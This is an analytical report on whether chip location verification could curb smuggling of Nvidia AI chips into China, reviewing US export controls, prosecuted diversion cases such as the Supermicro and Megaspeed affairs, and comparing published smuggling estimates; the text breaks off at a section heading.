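# Can chip location verification reduce the smuggling of AI chips into China?

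## US chip controls and how chips get round them

AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China. Middlemen get round the restrictions by ordering the hardware through companies in other countries, then sending it on to Chinese buyers. In this report, smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of US rules. It does not include a Chinese company renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, which the rules generally allow.

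Location verification means confirming where an exported chip is, for example by timing its replies over a network or sending an inspector. Congress is close to requiring exporters to do this. The question is whether it would reduce smuggling into China or only make smugglers change their methods.

Counting chips can mislead because they differ so much in computing power, so analysts also use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. By that measure, 400 of the older A100 chips equal 126 H100e, and about 80,000 chips, half of them the newer B200, equal about 141,000 H100e.

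### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces export controls. Its earlier measures against China covered chipmaking equipment or specific companies, such as Huawei, which it put on its Entity List in 2019. A company on that list needs a licence to receive US goods, which BIS usually refuses.

In October 2022 BIS went further and restricted a whole class of chips based on their performance. The rule's stated purpose was to cut China off from computing that could advance "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected this, telling Gerut that the United States overstretches the idea of national security and abuses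 export controls.

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links, and sold them legally until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume. Epoch AI argues that the tightenings of 2023 and 2025 both raised the incentive to smuggle. This seems plausible because each took a product off the legal market while demand for it remained.

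Policy changed again in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. An H200 therefore counts as smuggled only if it enters China without a licence. The approval did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300. By March 2026 Nvidia had begun to restart H200 production for Chinese customers, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

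The latest US controls cover intermediary countries. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Before then, a Thai or Malaysian company could generally buy these chips without a licence, and every large smuggling case now publicly known dates from that period.

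### From Nvidia to a warehouse in Southeast Asia

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells them mainly to server makers such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which build them into servers, commonly with eight chips each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how customers buy the chips. Some buy directly from Nvidia and some from a server maker. Others buy from small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer.

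Nvidia has the most information about a chip at the time of sale. *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, gives Taiwanese prosecutors' account of the sales procedure for Nvidia's top servers. The buyer must get onto an Nvidia whitelist and submit a statement of end use and end user, which both Nvidia and Supermicro review. The buyer may not resell the servers, and an order of eight or more also requires an on-site check. These checks are real obstacles, but most of them rely on documents that the buyer supplies, and they test the buyer's claims only once. If the servers leave the declared site a month later, Nvidia may not find out.

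A server maker knows who placed the order and where it delivered the servers. After delivery, it relies on the customer's word or an audit. It knows less if it sold through a distributor, because the distributor sells to a reseller, whose customer may be a company registered a few months earlier. BIS has export filings and any licence applications, which record quantities and declared end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records total past shipments but do not show the current inventory at any site. BIS's general record-keeping rules also do not require companies to keep inventory logs.

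US law gives sellers a limited reason to look into what happens to their chips after a sale. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. This standard is fairly demanding on exporters, because warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire and an exporter may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but to act against them the United States needs company records held abroad, and for a criminal case it needs an arrest or an extradition.

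Smuggled chips usually become hard to trace at the buyer of record, a company in Southeast Asia whose paperwork presents it as a cloud provider or data-centre operator. It may be a shell company, or a working business that also passes servers on. After it takes delivery, a freight company repacks the goods and ships them to China or Hong Kong. Apart from the brokers behind it, the buyer of record is often the only party that knows both the seller and the real customer. Secrecy matters less once the chips are in China, because selling them there is legal, according to Epoch AI.

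Countries along the smuggling route do not necessarily treat the trade as a crime. Breaching the US controls is not a criminal offence in Taiwan, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*, so prosecutors there have to rely on other laws. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Singapore does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", though its government promises to pursue fraud under its own law. Malaysia, however, introduced a permit requirement for exports and trans-shipments of advanced US chips in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

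Some chips travel in much smaller lots. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, far less than the sums in the criminal cases. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months, as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials.

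### The Supermicro servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men with ties to Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, a board member and the senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

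The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use, and that they helped prepare false records to get the orders past Supermicro's internal approval. According to prosecutors, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, after which a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

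Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of what was smuggled, at least $510 million worth of servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. The prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and that most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates from this that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. That seems fair, though the lower end depends on taking "most" to mean at least half.

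Supermicro's compliance team audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China by then, and the conspirators had staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Quartz (2026) reports that one defendant also steered the audit towards a reviewer he considered amenable, and that BIS froze all shipments to the company within days.

The Commerce Department then carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for it by reusing some of the dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything to look as if it had come from the factory. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

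Sun has since pleaded guilty, on 8 October 2026, to four counts covering export-control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027, reports Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it hard to deny that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the guilt of the other two, and no jury has yet weighed the evidence on the amounts.

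Supermicro itself is not a defendant. The company described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and in August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Singapore is also investigating, and its home affairs ministry has complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro. The company disputes that, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

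The buyers' identities are less certain. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm with links to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba among the final customers. Reuters could not verify the story, which it relayed in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and any use of banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

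### The Taiwanese indictments

In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026 in connection with 130 Supermicro servers containing B300 chips. The accused include a senior partner manager at Nvidia and two senior Supermicro employees. According to the prosecutors, 74 of the servers reached China and customs officers stopped the other 56 on their way out of Taiwan.

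Lianhe Zaobao gives the fullest account of the alleged method. In February 2025, the head of a server-trading company and its general manager arranged control of a Japanese company to use as a transit point, and began trying to get it onto Nvidia's whitelist. A Supermicro employee explained the review process to them so they could prepare the right documents, and asked the Nvidia manager for an allocation of servers. A dealer advanced the purchase money, which hid the true source of the funds from the review. Others made it look as though the servers were running in a Taiwanese data centre, in case anyone came to check.

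Supermicro delivered the servers in three batches in January and March 2026. Of the 66 servers in the first two batches, 16 went directly from Taiwan to China and 50 went through Indonesia. Eight from the last batch went through Japan and Hong Kong before customs intervened. Prosecutors say the two organisers made $21.2 million after the cost of the goods, or roughly $287,000 for each server that got through. The Supermicro employees allegedly earned sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

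Two of the nine have confessed to all charges, CNA reported. Prosecutors are seeking sentences of up to five years for the other seven. They call the Nvidia manager the "core figure" in the scheme, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. They do not accuse Nvidia or Supermicro of wrongdoing, and both companies say they are working with the authorities. If the charges hold up, the case shows a weakness in any safeguard that relies on the seller's own staff, because the people who ran the review were helping the buyer pass it.

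### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a gap between the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's AI chips) it reportedly imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI, quoting these figures, values the difference of about 50,000 GPUs at about $1.7 billion.

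A gap of that size needs explaining, but it does not prove that the chips are in China. Hardware can be in storage or in transit, and import totals and site inventories can include different things. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips was diverted to China. Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, re-exported any of its imports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that any of the hardware left the country, Tom's Hardware reported.

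Megaspeed's history explains some of the suspicion. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings described by Khaleej Times. International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International* notes that a gaming firm in Shenzhen is also called 7Road. When the news agency AFP rang the number on Megaspeed's website, the person who answered said it was a residential line.

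US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police also carried out an on-site check and questioned the chief executive, Alice Huang. According to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that the authorities investigated Huang and released her because they had no basis for prosecution, but the inquiry into the company continues.

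According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after news of an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, who had by then left the company, had turned the case into a political scandal. The same round included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024 and took Speedmatrix's entire business as collateral. Alibaba calls the listing an error and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Such a loan would be equally consistent with a plan to smuggle chips and a plan to rent computing power from Malaysia, which the rules generally allow.

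The effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argues that it will have almost no effect, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware counters that another rule already brings advanced AI chips under US control wherever they are made, so any licence application from Megaspeed now faces a presumption of denial. The Tom's Hardware reading seems better, because BIS kept the worldwide rule in its November amendments.

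Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, but it has not published how many it owns. As of early November 2026 no charges against the company were public, so the claims about the gap remain allegations.

### Hao Global and other brokers

The best-established smuggling case is one of the smaller ones. Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme to send $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China and Hong Kong between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the prosecutors' account in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets. The money for the purchases came from more than $50 million in wire transfers,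 which investigators traced to companies and people in China. Prosecutors said Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and described them on shipping documents as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers.

The US attorney in Houston called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. Prosecutors said they had seized millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and kept about $100 million more from going overseas, so the headline sum overstates the value of the chips that arrived. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

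Prosecutors have alleged similar schemes in other cases. In Florida, they allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a fake property company in Tampa as a front and got 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped two further attempts. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged a director over two companies' purchases of 917 servers from a local supplier, Aperia International, which also faces charges. US agencies said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office.

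Sellers' checks sometimes work. Gerut describes the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom US authorities accuse of using sham buyers in Thailand to obtain Nvidia servers for China. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which had chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

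## Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled

Published estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China are extrapolations from reported cases, because nobody has counted the chips. Three groups have explained their estimates in enough detail to analyze: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington; ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology; and Epoch AI.

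All three used Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers give each unknown, such as the number of sellers, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value from every range at random, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the range that holds the central 90% of results is the 90% interval. If the researchers chose an input range badly, the interval will be wrong however many times the computer repeats the calculation.

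### The 2023 forecast

In 2023 the trade still looked small. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a background study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described smuggling as already happening "to a limited extent", and most press reports that year concerned tens of chips at a time. In CNAS (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald expected smuggling to grow because the gap between the chips legally on sale in China and those on sale elsewhere would widen, and more controlled chips would be in circulation worldwide. They gave a 50% chance that Chinese actors would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.

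The same two authors later put the 2024 figure about eleven times higher than the forecast of 12,500. The later number also comes from a model, so it does not prove that the forecast was too low by that factor. But the forecast does look low, because journalists have reported single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which total 9,200.

### The CNAS model for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) draws on investigations by six news outlets and on an online search for H100 and H200 products. Grunewald and Fist ran automated queries on two Chinese shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao, and on Baidu Tieba, a forum also used as a marketplace, then checked each result by hand. They found 132 listings, 57 for whole servers and 75 for single cards.

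Some of the Tieba sellers reported their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If every listing represented that much stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips, which matches the authors' implied stock of about 100,000. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and one seller may run several shopfronts. They treat the search mainly as evidence that a market exists and do not use the stock figures directly in their estimate.

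The estimate comes mostly from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers openly advertising controlled chips, and the authors' search turned up a similar number. They thought the true figure could be half or double that, so they used a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For sales, they assumed between 17 and 1,000 chips a month per seller, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about 75 sellers with sales of 1,560 chips each a year, or roughly 118,000 chips in total, which accounts for most of their median estimate of about 140,000.

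The sales range is the weakest part of the estimate. According to Grunewald and Fist, press reports suggest average sales of about 200 chips per seller per year, which is the bottom of the range they used. Seventy sellers at that rate would move 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. Grunewald and Fist allowed for higher sales because some reported orders ran into the thousands and because reporters may have missed the most professional smugglers. Both seem to us fair reasons to adjust upward, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement.

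They also modelled a second route, in which real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips directly from server makers and divert some of them. They assumed one to ten companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. At the top of those ranges, this route alone would carry almost a million chips a year, which helps explain the overall interval's high upper end. They gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes look much more like the second route, so 20% may have been too low.

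The resulting 90% interval is about 17,000 to 770,000 chips. The paper says at one point that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but the model supports only its weaker statement that the total was more likely than not above 100,000. The authors add that they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties, which would make their estimates too high.

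### Epoch AI's first method: adding up known cases

Epoch AI's model, published in April 2026, combines two estimates of the total. One is based on the chips that leave legitimate supply chains (the diversion side), and the other on the chips on sale in China (the resale side).

The diversion estimate starts with a list of twelve alleged cases from indictments and investigative reporting, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, which together make up 89% of the total. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

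Next, Epoch AI discounts the list for doubtful claims. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then counts only about 80% of the remaining total (90% interval 61% to 94%) to allow for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoint of each range, the case-by-case discounts reduce the 282,000 H100e to about 190,000, and the general discount reduces that to about 150,000.

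In the last step, Epoch AI corrects for undetected smuggling by dividing the discounted total by a detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists learn about. The result depends heavily on this rate. If 150,000 diverted chips were known, the estimated total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, so the rough midpoint calculation above gives around 600,000 H100e. The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

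The report gives inconsistent 90% intervals for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The choice of interval hardly affects the central estimate, because the medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%), but it does change the low end of the estimated total. With 150,000 known chips, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of 190,000, while a rate of 60% implies 250,000.

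The 25% comes from an analogy with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier deals. The Supermicro case fits this argument well, since one indictment covered two years of purchases, but the analogy is loose. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion it usually misses, and nobody has published the results of a similar exercise for exported chips. Location verification could provide something similar, which is partly why Grunewald and Fist recommend it.

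Epoch AI's estimate also depends heavily on two cases. If prosecutors had unsealed the Supermicro indictment a few months later, the cases on Epoch AI's list would have totaled half as many H100e, although just as many chips would have been in China. The estimate would then have been far lower unless Epoch AI had also chosen a lower detection rate.

News since April has both raised and lowered the total for the list of known cases. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, though it has not said how many it found there (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the list's undiscounted total falls from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000.

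However, Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that US authorities announced an arrest on 1 October over servers worth more than $300 million. A company called Earthmade Computer allegedly helped send the servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's list has no entry under that name. Grunewald also relays a report by The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. That would be more than Epoch AI's entire list, but the claim comes from two people who know her, and some of the chips may be ones that Megaspeed bought.

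Epoch AI's researchers already assume in their estimate of the total that about three-quarters of smuggling had gone unnoticed, so some of it should come to light later. A new case is a reason to raise the estimate only if it is larger, or comes sooner, than expected under that assumption.

### Epoch AI's second method: counting sellers

The resale side of Epoch AI's estimate follows the CNAS approach of multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses the CNAS range of 38 to 150 sellers. For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists reported on the number of sellers that year and the market could have grown or shrunk. It also mostly keeps the CNAS range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year.

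The exception is the H20 ban of April to July 2025, for which Epoch AI allows for sellers moving chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year. This accounts for one company, Gate of the Era, which reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in those months.

A Financial Times investigation found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the US tightened export controls. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Sales contracts are better evidence than online listings because they record a price and quantity that a buyer agreed to.

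Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55% were B200s. Its own estimate for 2025 averages about 70,000 chips a quarter, so the Financial Times figure would be roughly a third of that. But the newspaper was describing an unusual period in which Chinese buyers had just lost their main legal supply, so it would be a mistake to multiply $1 billion by four to get an annual figure.

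Some final users arrange the import themselves, so their chips never pass through sellers a reporter could find. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips go through visible middlemen (90% interval 57% to 96%) and scales up its estimate to include the rest. It argues that middlemen have little reason to hide, since selling these chips is legal in China, and that all known diversion cases involved middlemen. The known cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because cases without middlemen would be the hardest to discover.

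The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion, to get 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says this would be about a third of all the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

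The blended interval is narrower than either of the two it combines, and its lower end is well above both of theirs (180,000 and 230,000). This happens because the simulation averages a random draw from each estimate, and the two draws are rarely both very low. Epoch AI acknowledges the effect. The narrowing is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated. If they share errors, or if one method is wrong, the lower end should probably be closer to 200,000. For the same reason, Epoch AI's remark that the total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e seems too strong. Its diversion estimate alone leaves a fair chance that the total is smaller.

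### ChinaTalk and the comparison

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates smuggling as part of a count of China's computing power. For 2024 it uses the CNAS median. For 2025 Zakaria ran a similar simulation, adjusted for the H20 ban, the arrival of Blackwell chips and the Financial Times report, and got a median of 312,000 H100e, which brings the total for the two years to 452,000.

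Zakaria converts CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips to 140,000 H100e, on the grounds that smugglers prefer the best chips. But CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, which would lower the figure to about 103,000 H100e. Zakaria also calculates the interval for the two years combined by adding the two low ends and the two high ends. This makes it wider than a true 90% interval, unless the errors in the two years always go in the same direction.

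The figures below are medians from Epoch AI's comparison of the three models, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI calculated the two-year chip count in the ChinaTalk column by adding the CNAS and ChinaTalk results.

| | Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
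| Chips, both years | no estimate | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% above ChinaTalk's in number of chips, but 54% above it in computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The gaps differ because the two groups assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, and a B200 counts for about 2.5 H100e. Comparing one group's chip count with another's H100e figure can therefore give a false impression of agreement or disagreement.

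### Data, judgement and what the agreement is worth

Some of the inputs to these estimates are observations. Prosecutors have put dollar values on the servers in several cases, journalists have counted sellers and seen contracts, and Nvidia publishes how fast its chips run. Even these inputs are uncertain, because most of the charges remain unproven and sellers may exaggerate.

The totals depend most on judgements, including those about the detection rate, the sales of a typical seller, the share of trade that goes through visible middlemen, and the fraction of Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China. Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but it produced those for 2024 by dividing its annual total in line with Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so they are not evidence of when smuggling rose or fell.

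A single case can change such judgements substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment. After the news, Zakaria raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. If the prosecutors are right, the chips in that case were already in China when ChinaTalk made its earlier estimate.

The three models draw on the same sources, so their fairly close medians do not amount to three separate measurements. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and bases its 2025 method on the CNAS one. The resale side of Epoch AI's model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. All three models rely on the same small group of press investigations from 2024, including the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 sellers. If that count is badly off, all three estimates will be off in the same direction.

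Epoch AI's diversion estimate is more independent, since it relies mainly on indictments and the Megaspeed figures. Its median of 530,000 H100e is fairly close to the resale estimate's 700,000, and this agreement deserves some weight. However, five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the chips in the Financial Times investigation may be the same ones that the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted. More importantly, the agreement depends on the assumed detection rate. With about 150,000 H100e known after discounts, a rate of 21% would give about the same figure as the resale median, while a rate of 60% would give 250,000. Epoch AI chose 25% based on studies of other crimes.

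ChinaTalk also tried to check its total for China by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services and training runs need. In a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino arrived at 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as Zakaria's total from counting chips. Corvino and Zakaria did not compare their work until they had finished.

This check is more independent, but it provides very little evidence about smuggling. The workloads Corvino counts need about 558,000 H100e, and he gets to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. If the share were 24%, the total would drop by about 465,000, more than ChinaTalk's entire estimate for smuggled chips. Zakaria's total also includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which he calls the most uncertain part of the count. A better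 test would use records that none of the models rely on, such as the customs data in which Juniewicz found a large mismatch (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

### Estimates that reach into 2026

Epoch AI published a model of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025 that laid out its inputs, but no one has done the same for 2026. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assumed smugglers would take 4% of the chips that US companies planned to produce in 2026, or 276,000 chips. Because this figure is an assumption, it should not be cited as a measurement.

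A much higher estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity use, not counting the H20 and similar chips.

SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculates that 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s if the figure covers only the chips' rated power, and fewer if it includes cooling and the rest of the data centre. Grunewald says the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 80,000 chips. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly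 1.2 million chips.

Any of these conversions gives more than 2 million H100e, well above the top of Epoch AI's interval. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. The rest is hard to explain because SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the mix of chips or how it converts them into power. The firm also says that the US Commerce Department has reached a similar figure, but Thomas notes in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit* that the firm offered no evidence. For now, the 1.5-gigawatt figure is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's range seriously, but it is a weak basis for replacing that range.

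In December, SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) used public trade statistics to estimate that the suspicious shipments in 2026 alone were worth about $11 billion or more. It reports average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia. $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips if every unit were an eight-chip AI server priced at about $400,000. This conversion is very rough because the customs category also covers ordinary servers.

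Estimates of the other parts of China's computing power are no more stable. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad made up more than a third of the total. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. Nvidia denies that smuggling is significant, calling it "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

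## Why smuggling is hard to measure, and the claim that it is negligible

To count smuggled chips directly, someone would have to compare what Nvidia and the server makers sold with what is running in China. But sellers lose track of their products soon after delivery, and Chinese owners have no reason to publish an inventory.

### Why there is no direct count

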